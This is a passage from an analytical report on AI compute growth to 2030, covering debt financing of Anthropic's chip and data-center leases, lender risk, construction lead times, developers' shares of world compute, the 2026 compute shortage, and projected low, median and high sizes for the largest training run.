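If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Senior lenders receive the proceeds first, and Broadcom covers their remaining shortfall, up to a reported $29 billion. Junior lenders get only what is left after the senior lenders are repaid. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe the senior lenders $10 billion and the junior lenders would lose everything.

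The gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B is an upper limit on how much investors value Broadcom's guarantee, because part of the gap reflects the value of being repaid first.

The guarantee has only a modest effect on the cost of the debt. The three tranches together cost about 6% a year. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years takes about $8.2 billion a year at 6%, $8.8 billion at 8.5% and $9.1 billion at 10%. Anthropic could probably afford the 11% higher payments at a 10% rate. It is less clear that enough lenders would take $34.5 billion of unguaranteed debt at any normal interest rate. Some potential buyers of the B tranche declined because Anthropic would not show them detailed accounts, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*.

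Data-center construction uses a similar arrangement. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of capacity, which they lease to Fluidstack, a cloud company that rents it to Anthropic. Lenders provide the money before the buildings exist, and Google has promised to cover part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At Lake Mariner in New York, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay to end it. The developer, TeraWulf, bears the construction risk. Lenders still charged 7.75% interest on the $3.2 billion for that site, perhaps because the project could run late and Google's support is limited.

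The buildings require about $10.6 billion of debt per gigawatt. With the chips, the total is roughly $45 billion, close to Huang's figure of $50 billion.

Events since August mostly support Epoch's conclusion. In October, Blackstone and three banks arranged another $63 billion for Broadcom chips that Anthropic will lease from 2027. About $18 billion of it (29%) is junior debt, compared with 13% in the earlier deal. Investors therefore took on more of the risk, although Blackstone's funds received a yield above 10% in return, according to Observer's *Why Blackstone's President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026). In late November, investor demand allowed SpaceX to enlarge a separate chip financing to about $44 billion.

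The two Anthropic chip deals add up to $97.5 billion, about what Epoch estimated in 2024 for the hardware of a six-month run of 2e29 FLOP. So one developer has already arranged roughly enough money for a run at the combined ceiling, though it will also use the chips for many other things. Money limits how fast the whole industry grows much more than it limits the size of one run.

### The case that capital is the bottleneck

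*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article in The Information, draws on comments from executives at Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and constantly raise money to buy more. They say lenders worry that chips lose value within six years and that all the demand comes from a few large customers. But CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said that capital markets will always fund contracts with investment-grade customers, and Lambda's finance chief, Charles Fisher, thought the problem was often timing more than money. Their comments suggest a financing problem for smaller companies and customers with weak credit more than a general shortage of capital.

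Anthropic could borrow the $50 billion cheaply because two of its suppliers, Broadcom and Google, guaranteed the debt. The borrowing therefore reflects lenders' trust in those suppliers as much as their trust in Anthropic. Blackstone expects rating agencies to give Anthropic BB+, just below investment grade (Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*).

A supplier can guarantee only a limited amount. In the October deal, Broadcom promised to pay the difference if the racks fetch less than 72.5% of the amount still owed on the lease. It estimates that this could cost up to $43 billion, on top of the $29 billion from the earlier deal. Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that more such deals within a short time would increase its risk (Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026)).

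Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to finance more than 20 GW this way through 2028. At $34.5 billion of debt per gigawatt, 20 GW would require about $690 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion as in October, its guarantees would total up to $470 billion, less whatever customers had already repaid. Otherwise, lenders would have to accept much more unguaranteed debt, or other companies would have to provide some of the guarantees.

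Google also guarantees leases. It could owe up to $44 billion if they all defaulted, but records a liability of only $815 million, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*. The small figure is reasonable if defaults are unlikely and independent, but they would not be independent because many of the leases depend on the same customer.

Semafor's *Anthropic needs a co-signer* compares these arrangements with the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA, which guaranteed more than $1 trillion of debt before the 2008 financial crisis. When rating agencies downgraded the insurers, every bond they had insured lost its rating too. The comparison is imperfect because Broadcom and Google have large businesses apart from their guarantees. But both sell to the AI industry, so a slump in AI would reduce their income just as the guarantees came due. The Straits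 Times' *Google's backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic* describes the same worry as circularity, where companies support each other financially and a setback at one spreads to the others.

Broadcom has also agreed to let Anthropic cover up to $42 billion of lease payments with convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares, so part of Broadcom's rent depends on Anthropic's success. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Anthropic's borrowing would therefore become more expensive when it had less revenue to pay for it.

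Hyperscalers shift risk in similar ways. For Meta's Hyperion site, a joint venture with the fund manager Blue Owl sold $27 billion of bonds at 6.58% interest, compared with about 5.5% on Meta's own bonds. Meta can leave the lease every four years, which keeps the debt off its balance sheet. If it leaves and the site sells for too little, it must compensate investors (Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street*). Corporate debt figures therefore understate how much the industry has promised to pay.

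### What would make lenders stop

Slower revenue growth is the most obvious thing that could make lenders pull back. Google expects servers to last six years and data centers seven to 40. If 65% of capex goes to equipment that lasts six years, the rest lasts 20 years and investors want a 6% annual return, each $1 trillion of capex has to bring in about $160 billion a year after running costs. Spending from 2027 to 2030 would then have to bring in about $1.7 trillion a year on the 2.5x path and $4.9 trillion on the 4x path. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Even 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year, so lenders have little reason to worry yet. They would have more reason if growth dropped to a few percent a quarter while new servers were still being delivered.

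Lenders also depend on the resale value of chips. A used chip competes with new ones, so if performance per dollar rises 1.49x a year, a chip loses about a third of its value every year. The table compares the chip's falling value with the balance on a five-year loan at 6% for the full purchase price.

| Years after purchase | Still owed, per $100 | Value of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $82 | $67 |
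| 2 | $63 | $45 |
| 3 | $44 | $30 |
| 4 | $22 | $20 |

At the worst point, after about three years, selling the chips would cover roughly 70% of the debt. That would be nearly enough to repay the senior lenders in the October deal, who supplied 69% of the money, but would leave little for the junior lenders. Lending would be safer if chips improved more slowly. At 1.3x a year, the chips would be worth at least 93% of the debt throughout the loan.

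Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, thinks lenders give too little weight to the chance of finding a second customer. Some evidence supports him. The price of renting AI chips rose by around 30% in early 2026, and CoreWeave says even its oldest chips still earn good returns. But those prices come from a shortage. If Anthropic defaulted, it would most likely be when demand for AI was weak, and many racks would then come up for sale at once. An analyst at the rating agency KBRA has pointed out that TPUs could be especially hard to find new customers for, because fewer companies use them than use Nvidia's GPUs.

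Some lenders may stop lending because they already hold as much AI debt as they want. The Bank of England reported in November that some private credit funds wanted to sell part of their AI and data-center holdings for this reason. Insurers and pension funds have far more money, but they also limit how much they lend to one industry. They would probably all reconsider after the first large default.

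A lending freeze would reduce new compute only after a delay. Lenders have already committed the money in existing deals, and most chips and buildings under construction would still be completed. If lending froze in 2028, the largest effect on new compute would come in 2029 and 2030.

### Longer lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argue that investment will slow down even if investors remain willing to pay. Returns are too uncertain for investors to increase spending a thousandfold at once, even if they are convinced that more compute makes better AI. They would rather spend ten times as much, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next tenfold increase. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. In one economic model, GATE, the optimal choice is to invest $25 trillion immediately, a result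 Edelman and Ho call dubious.

Each of these steps takes longer than the one before, because larger investments run into slower kinds of construction:

| Main constraint | Value of a developer's compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
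| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The lead time rises by about 4.5 years between $30 million and $300 billion, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase.

Edelman and Ho then apply this to OpenAI, which in mid-2025 had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. A trillion dollars is 67 times as much. Without longer lead times, OpenAI would get there in

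log 67 / log 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years, or around the end of 2030

They find that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. The delay seems too long at first, because a factor of 67 is only 1.8 tenfold increases, and adding one year for each gives about 2032.

The difference arises because the delays accumulate. Suppose that multiplying the compute by 2.2 takes one year today. Once the stock has grown tenfold, it takes two years, and close to a trillion dollars it takes 2.8. OpenAI has to go through 5.3 of these steps, at an average of 1.9 years each:

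5.3 × 1.9 ≈ 10 years, or around 2035

Growth in spending would slow from 2.2x a year to about 1.5x after the first tenfold increase and 1.3x near the end. With chips improving 1.49x a year, growth in computing power would fall from 3.3x a year to 2.2x and then 2.0x.

The calculation assumes that investors wait for the results of one step before beginning the next. If they overlap the steps, a longer lead time delays every project once but does not reduce the growth rate, and the answer is 2032. So far, companies have overlapped them. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, both faster than the 2.2x in the example.

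Overlapping projects gets riskier as lead times grow. If spending grows 1.7x a year, a company has to order 2.9 times what it is currently receiving when projects take two years, and 4.9 times when they take three. At 2.7x annual growth, a three-year lead time raises that to nearly 20 times. The company has to place these orders before it knows what the latest models will earn. Investors willing to overlap one-year projects may refuse to overlap three-year ones. The actual date is probably between the two dates, and closer to 2032 while revenue keeps rising.

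Edelman and Ho acknowledge that the delays could be shorter or longer. Better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's economic value before companies deploy it, which would shorten the wait. Developers can also speed up construction. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, although a gigawatt site typically takes about two years. Developers can start the permit process before they have funding, governments could expedite projects, and robots might eventually do some of the building. But a shortage of trained workers could lengthen the delays, and how much time extra money can save is largely unknown.

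They are also unsure how large the effect is. Their main estimate is that lead times grow by a year per tenfold increase, but they mention that the figure might be eight months or four. By the same calculation, the trillion-dollar stock would come in 2034 if lead times grow by eight months per tenfold increase, and in 2032 if they grow by four.

### Growth when money is the limit

All three cases start from spending of $1 trillion in 2027. In the low case, lenders and shareholders refuse to let spending grow faster than the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, which grows 1.23x a year. In the middle case, spending grows 1.45x a year, near the lower end of the growth that analysts expect for 2027. In the high case, it continues to grow at the recent rate of 1.7x a year.

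| Growth in spending per year | Spending in 2030 | New compute, if performance per dollar grows 1.3x | If it grows 1.49x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 1.23x | $1.9 trillion | 1.6x | 1.8x |
| Middle, 1.45x | $3.0 trillion | 1.9x | 2.2x |
| High, 1.7x | $4.9 trillion | 2.2x | 2.5x |

The middle case gives growth of about 2x a year, less than the 2.3x that memory would allow or the 2.5x that fabs would. Money could therefore limit growth more than memory or fabs do between 2028 and 2030, although it is not holding back growth now. A surge in AI revenue could lift spending above the high case, but while memory and fab capacity are short, much of the extra money would go into higher prices. Performance per dollar would then improve more slowly, and new compute would grow less than the extra spending would otherwise allow.

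## How much of the world's AI chips one training run can use

Memory, fabs, power and money limit how fast the world can add AI chips, but the largest training run can grow faster than that for a while. Astra used about 250,000 H100e, or roughly 1% of the AI computing power operating in mid-2026, so a later run can also grow by taking a larger share:

**growth in the largest run = growth in the world's computing power × growth in one developer's share × growth in the part of its chips that the run uses × growth in run length**

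Suppose the world's AI computing power grows 2.5x a year, the developer's share of it 1.3x, the fraction of that share used for the largest training run 1.2x, and the run's length 1.3x. The compute used in the largest run then grows about 5x a year, double the 2.5x growth in supply. Only the growth in supply can continue indefinitely, because neither share can exceed 100% and run length has a practical limit of about nine months.

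### What the leading developers use

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute, and the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half. Epoch AI published updated estimates in September:

| Developer | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
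|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million | 4% |

The shares depend on how quickly buyers install their chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. In You's estimate, a chip takes about three months to start work, so 16 million were operating by then. If it takes six months, 12 million were operating, and the five developers had 51% of them.

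Much of the remaining compute serves cloud customers, smaller developers and recommender systems, which choose the ads and videos that people see online.

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company disclosed its data-center power, which was 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that this powered 1.7 million H100 equivalents, assuming that OpenAI added each chip type in proportion to Nvidia's sales. The estimate would be 1.3 million if every chip were an H100 and 2.3 million if every chip were a Blackwell. The true number could be up to 30% lower if OpenAI's power figure includes cooling, which Epoch thinks is unlikely.

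As a check, Epoch divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices and got 1.6 million H100e for 2025. But the same method gave about 510,000 for 2024, compared with 390,000 from the power data. OpenAI's computing power therefore grew 4.5x in 2025 based on the power data and 3.2x based on spending, so the usual figure of 4x a year is less certain than the total for 2025.

The estimate for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap, or the memo could be wrong. The estimates for Google and Meta are even less certain, because both companies also use their chips for advertising and other products, and Google rents many of its chips out.

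### How fast their shares are growing

More recent evidence on growth comes mostly from spending. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. It puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

Computing power normally grows faster than spending because chips deliver more of it per dollar over time. If computing power per dollar improved 1.3x to 1.5x a year, OpenAI's computing power would grow 3.9x to 4.5x and Anthropic's 5x to 6x. But chip rental prices rose in 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter compute came through short-term deals, which cost significantly more than long contracts. Some of the extra spending therefore bought no extra computing power.

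Plans for electric power suggest slower growth. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that Anthropic should have more than 3.5 GW in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027. With computation per watt improving 1.4x a year, its computing power would grow about 3.5x in 2026 and 2.8x in 2027. OpenAI has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, its computing power would grow about 3.5x a year from the end of 2025.

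You estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but the amount of new compute added has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024, and the stock's growth should approach that rate. The two developers are therefore probably still gaining share, though perhaps only slowly by 2027.

### When the headroom ends

If developers' computing power grows by a factor d each year and the world's by w, their share multiplies by d / w. The time until it reaches a given level is

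**years = log(final share / starting share) / log(d / w)**

You's example starts from a combined 20% share for OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026. The table applies the formula to his growth rates and some slower ones.

| Two developers' growth | World's growth | Years to reach 50% | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3x | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 4x | 2.5x | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 3.5x | 2.5x | 2.7 | 4.1 |
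| 3x | 2.5x | 5.0 | 7.6 |

With their computing power growing 4x a year, the two developers would have 80% of the world's total by 2031 if that total grows 3x a year, or by mid-2029 if it grows 2.5x. All five developers together start with about 38%, so if they all grew 4x a year, they would reach 80% between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

An 80% share is probably too generous a limit, because other users would start losing chips before then. Suppose the world has 100 million H100e and the two developers use 50 million. If supply grows 2.5x in a year and the developers' needs grow 4x, the world will have 250 million and the developers will need 200 million, which leaves everyone else with the same 50 million as before. Above a 50% share, the developers could keep growing 4x a year only by taking chips that others already use. If supply grew 3x a year, that threshold would be two-thirds. The developers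 would reach the threshold around mid-2028 with supply growing 2.5x, or in late 2030 with supply growing 3x.

Developers can sometimes take over chips that others are using, but at a high price. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100 equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on cloud computing in 2025. Many other chips are committed under long-term contracts.

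Once developers can't increase their share of the world's AI chips, their total computing power can grow only as fast as the world's. The largest run doesn't have to slow down immediately, as Epoch AI points out, because a developer can put a larger share of its chips into that run. Once developers can't do that or train for longer, the largest run can grow only 2.5x a year if the world's supply grows 2.5x a year.

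The supply of AI chips is also growing partly because AI is taking a larger share of the world's wafers. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, the podcaster Dwarkesh breaks the 3x annual growth in developers' compute into 1.4x from better chips, 1.2x from new fabs and 1.8x from AI taking wafers from other devices. He expects the shift of wafers to AI to start running out by the end of 2027. The other two factors alone would give growth of 1.7x a year.

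### Training, experiments and serving users

The 2024 study by Epoch AI assumed that a single developer might own 10 to 40% of the world's data-center GPUs and use about 80% of its compute to train new models. The 80% comes from a rule of thumb that developers should spend about as much compute on serving a model as on training it. If each new model takes four times as much training compute as the one before, a developer that is serving the old model while training the new one splits its compute 1 to 4:

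4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

Epoch's 2030 ceilings for power and chips are based on one training run using about 26% of the world's chips. A developer would reach that share if it had a third of the world's chips and used 80% of them for the run. Astra's share was far smaller. If OpenAI's computing power kept growing 4x a year, the company had about 3.5 million H100e in mid-2026, or 14% of the world's operating total, and Astra used 7% of OpenAI's share.

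The rule of thumb leaves out experiments, which take much of developers' compute. The table shows how OpenAI and Anthropic have split their compute spending between research and development (R&D, including training) and serving users.

| Developer and period | R&D, including training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about three-quarters | about a quarter |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
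| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 66% | at most 34% |

The 2025 figures for Anthropic come from Epoch AI, and the 2026 figures come from Tom's Hardware's analysis of the company's IPO filing. R&D includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, so not all of it is research in the usual sense. At most 27% of compute spending in 2026 went to serving paying customers, and up to another 7% went to serving free users.

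Final training runs were a small part of R&D. OpenAI spent about $500 million on them in 2024, or 7% of its $6.8 billion in total compute spending. That covered the final runs of all the models it released, so the largest run cost less.

The Chinese developer MiniMax spent a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs than OpenAI did. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders what works and skip many experiments. But they found that MiniMax's share falls by almost half, to about 12%, when its video models are excluded, and that Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, has a share close to OpenAI's. All three companies' shares were far below 80%.

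These yearly figures understate how much larger a single run could be, because a run lasts only part of the year. A run that uses a quarter of a company's chips for three months uses only about 6% of the company's compute for the year. OpenAI could therefore have more than tripled the number of chips in its largest run without drastically changing its annual budget.

Developers can also change their priorities quickly. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, yet GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

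A developer's chips are spread across different sites, which limits how many it can use in one training run. At 4x annual growth, OpenAI would have about 7 million H100e at the end of 2026, but its Abilene site has only 1 million. A run that used the whole site would use less than 15% of the company's computing power. Using a larger share would require bigger sites or training across several. Anthropic faces a further limit because its chips come from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and coordinating such different hardware in a single run would be hard.

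### The compute crunch of 2026

In the spring of 2026, demand for AI models outgrew the capacity to serve them. Amodei said Anthropic had planned for usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter it grew at an annual rate of 80-fold (Infobae's *La IA crece más rápido de lo que su propio creador puede*, 2026). Some of Claude's heaviest users reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, and Anthropic made sessions use up those limits faster at peak times (Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*).

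OpenAI closed its video app Sora, partly to free chips for coding and business products. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, the number of tokens processed through OpenAI's developer interface rose from 6 billion a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion at the end of March 2026, a rate of about 9x a year. The spot price for renting a Blackwell chip rose 48% in two months, to $4.08 an hour.

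Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI compared supply and demand more systematically in May. They calculated how many tokens per second the world's Blackwell chips, which make up about 40% of all AI computing power, could generate with Kimi K2.6, a large open Chinese model. The result was 20 billion for short requests but only 500 million for very long ones, such as those of coding agents. They estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second, so chips were clearly scarce only for long requests. The growth rates were more worrying, because demand was rising about 10x a year and capacity 3.4x.

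Token counts are a weak measure of demand for computing power, because a small model needs far fewer operations per token than a large one. Supply may also have grown faster than Emberson and Sevilla expected. Epoch AI found in November that the capacity to serve AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6x. Even 4.6x is less than half the estimated 10x growth in demand.

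The shortage continued into the autumn. In its IPO filing, Anthropic said customer demand exceeded its available compute, and in September its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, called compute the bottleneck for all the company's progress. Industry revenue also grew faster than the supply of chips. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* puts that revenue at an annual rate of $345 billion in October, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier.

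Demand shows some signs of weakening. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that companies have begun to limit their engineers' spending on AI, and that Meta and Microsoft are encouraging staff to use in-house alternatives to Claude. In a sample of 85,000 businesses, the share paying for Anthropic's products has barely risen since July. But daily use of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has grown tenfold since early August, so some demand has moved from one developer to another.

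### The case that serving users will limit training

A large training run competes for chips with paying customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 for each dollar of compute it used to serve customers, whereas a training run earns nothing until the model is finished.

Dwarkesh points out that if a developer's revenue grows 10x a year and its computing power only 3x, it has to earn 3.3 times as much from each chip. It can do that by raising its margins or using more of its chips to serve customers. A higher market price for compute would also raise what each chip earns. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute, so using every chip for this would increase serving capacity at least 3.7-fold. That would cover roughly one year of such growth and leave no compute for research.

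Large runs would also cost more if chip rents rose. Dwarkesh calculates that an H100 able to do the work of a software engineer could rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times its current spot price. Astra's run took about 630 million H100e-hours, which would cost around $1.2 billion at that spot price and $18 billion at 15 times the price. Dwarkesh accepts that rents might not rise this far, since millions of additional AI engineers could reduce the value of each one.

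### The case that training can take a larger share

So far, developers have not sacrificed research to serve more customers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, yet the share of its compute spending used to serve paying customers fell from 44% to 27%. It spent at least two-thirds on R&D even though it could have sold more, and rented expensive short-term capacity when demand exceeded its supply. These choices are better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than any general argument about revenue. At OpenAI, however, the share spent on serving customers moved in the opposite direction in 2025.

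Developers have good reason to keep compute for training, because a model's price depends on how much better it is than its competitors, and new models soon make it obsolete. Dwarkesh argues that a company using most of its compute to serve customers would be implying that AI progress had stalled. Better models and software also let the same chips serve more customers, which frees other chips for training.

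The largest run uses so few of a developer's chips that it can grow by taking chips from other research, without taking any from customers. If R&D uses half of OpenAI's chips, doubling Astra's share of the company's chips from 7% to 14% would take about a sixth of those left for other research. OpenAI would have to delay some experiments, which could slow progress on later models.

### How much growth the headroom could add

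The cases below start from Astra, which used 7% of the chips of a developer with 14% of the world's computing power. The last column spreads the increase evenly over four years.

| | Developer's share of the world | Run's part of its chips | Run's share of the world | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% | 10% | 1.5% | 1.1x |
| Middle | 25% | 25% | 6% | 1.6x |
| High | 33% | 50% | 17% | 2.0x |
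| Epoch's 2024 assumption | 33% | 80% | 26% | 2.3x |

In the low case, the chip shortage continues and most new chips go to serving users. In the middle case, the developer must use about half its research chips for one run, and either use a much larger site or spread the run over several sites. In the high case, the run takes nearly all the developer's research chips, which the developer could probably justify for only a few months. Under Epoch's assumption, the run would also take chips from customers. The middle case seems the most plausible because, although it needs a large change in priorities, it leaves chips for both experiments and customers.

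Developers may not raise the share of their chips used in a single training run at a steady pace. If OpenAI raised its share from 7% to 25% for its next run, a year after Astra, that change alone would multiply the run's compute by 3.5. Later runs would then have much less room to grow faster than the company's total computing power.

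## Low, median and high growth paths to 2030

The annual growth in the largest training run's compute equals the growth in the world's supply of AI computing power times the growth in the share that one run uses. The limits on memory, fabs and money suggest that supply will grow 1.8x to 2.5x a year until 2030. A rising share could multiply that annual growth by a further 1.1x to 2x. These ranges give three paths, all starting from Astra's 1e27 FLOP in September 2026.

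| Path | Growth in supply | Extra growth from a rising share | Growth in the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.8x to 2.2x | 1.1x | about 2x to 2.5x |
| Median | 1.9x to 2.2x | 1.6x | about 3x to 3.5x |
| High | 2.5x | 1.6x to 2x | 4x to 5x |

These ranges are based on reasoning, not measured probabilities. "Median" here means the path that seems most plausible, and the actual outcome could fall outside all three ranges.

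The paths assume that runs last as long as Astra's and get as much computation out of each H100e. Running for six months instead of three and a half, and making full use of 8-bit arithmetic, could together multiply a run's compute by 3.4, or about 1.4x a year until mid-2030. But Astra may already have used 8-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier training runs have settled at around two months. The paths could therefore prove too low, but these gains are too uncertain to rely on.

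### The low path

On the low path, spending on AI chips slows and new chips go mostly to serving customers. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of spending on AI accelerators by 28% for 2028, 41% for 2029 and 40% for 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*. SemiAnalysis now expects $923 billion in 2030, more than double its estimate for 2026. Doubling in four years requires growth of only 1.2x a year. If performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49x a year, new compute would grow about 1.8x a year.

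EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at AI developers, tighter financing and delays to 5.8 GW of US data centers. Part of the cut also comes from SemiAnalysis assuming lower prices for Nvidia chips. But it reduced its forecast of power demand in 2030 by 34%, according to UDN's *SemiAnalysis下修全球AI伺服器資本支出 台、美供應鏈同步受衝擊*, so it must also expect far fewer chips.

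Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum, doubts that demand changed so much. He noted that, ten days earlier, SemiAnalysis had identified more than 9 GW of capacity behind SpaceX's expansion plans. Newman thinks the plans for 2027 and most of 2028 are largely set, which would leave 2029 and 2030 as the years when spending could still fall short.

The IEA's outlook also fits the low path. The agency expects another $4 trillion of data-center investment by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable. That is about $1 trillion a year, or no growth beyond the level analysts expect for 2027.

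Recent runs have not taken a rising share of the world's chips either. *AI in 2030* estimated that a single frontier run used about 2.5% of installed computing power, compared with roughly 1% for Astra. Astra's run came 14 months after Grok 4's and was only twice the size, which is growth of 1.8x a year.

The main objection to the low path is that developers could exceed it with hardware already on the way. At 2x a year, the largest run of mid-2030 would use 1.4e28 FLOP, but Meta's Hyperion site could complete a run of 2.4e28 FLOP by July 2028. For growth to stay this low, every leading developer would have to spend several years keeping its largest run well below what its sites allow.

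### The median path

The median path combines the middle case for money, in which supply grows 1.9x to 2.2x a year, with the middle case for one run's share of the world's chips, which rises from 1% to about 6%.

OpenAI's longer record supports this path better than the comparison with Grok 4 does. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra, OpenAI's largest training run grew about 50-fold, or 3.1x a year. That period includes both a rapid buildout and the pause when reinforcement learning made larger runs less urgent.

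The median path's weak point is its assumption that the share of compute going to the largest training run will rise, reversing the recent decline. That depends on developers finding that a much larger run improves their models enough to justify using chips that could otherwise run experiments or serve customers. If they don't, growth would follow the low path instead.

### The high path

Growth of 4x to 5x a year requires every input to grow faster than planned. Spending would have to keep growing 1.7x a year, with investors covering the widening gap between capex and cash flow. Memory would have to grow a little faster than its middle case of 2.3x, and the largest run would need 6 to 14% of the world's chips. Such a run would probably have to span several sites. Developers have some experience with this. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes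 that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 were each trained across multiple clusters.

The best argument for the high path is that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the AI buildout. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* compares the firm's current estimate of the 2027 accelerator market, $720 billion, with an older figure of $125 billion. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Kantrowitz in October, in *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?*, that many of the large numbers in circulation were still too small, though his firm cut its own forecast the following month.

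Those forecasts underestimated spending, however, and part of the extra money paid for more expensive chips and memory. New compute has kept growing at about 2.5x a year since 2024, even as spending forecasts rose. The past underestimates are therefore evidence that investors will pay more than expected, but weaker evidence that factories can deliver more.

### What each growth rate implies for mid-2030

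The next table shows the largest training run projected for mid-2030, 3.8 years after Astra. It also shows the projection at the same growth rates starting from Grok 4, at 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025.

| Growth per year | From Astra (FLOP) | From Grok 4 (FLOP) | H100e | Power | Cost to build | First limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4e28 | 1.6e28 | 1 to 3.5 million | 0.3 to 1 GW | $15 to $50 billion | developers' priorities |
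| 2.5x | 3.3e28 | 4.9e28 | 2 to 8 million | 0.7 to 2.3 GW | $30 to $110 billion | money |
| 3.3x | 9e28 | 2e29 | 7 to 23 million | 2 to 6.5 GW | $100 to $320 billion | money |
| 4x | 1.9e29 | 5e29 | 14 to 49 million | 4 to 14 GW | $200 to $680 billion | power |
| 5x | 4.5e29 | 1.6e30 | 33 to 113 million | 9 to 31 GW | $460 billion to $1.6 trillion | power, then memory |
| 4x until 2028, then 2.5x | 6e28 | 1.6e29 | 4 to 15 million | 1.2 to 4 GW | $60 to $210 billion | money |

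The hardware figures are for runs projected from Astra. The high end of each range scales up from Astra's 250,000 H100e and three-and-a-half-month run. The low end assumes a six-month run in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. Runs projected from Grok 4 need proportionally more hardware, up to 3.4 times as much if compute grows 5x a year.

Astra needed about 1 kilowatt per H100e, including cooling. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the New Carlisle data center at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100e, or $50,000 each. If both power and cost per H100e fall by a factor of 1.4 each year, an H100e in mid-2030 will need 280 watts and cost $14,000. The cost column shows the cost of a whole site, which the developer can use for other work after the training run.

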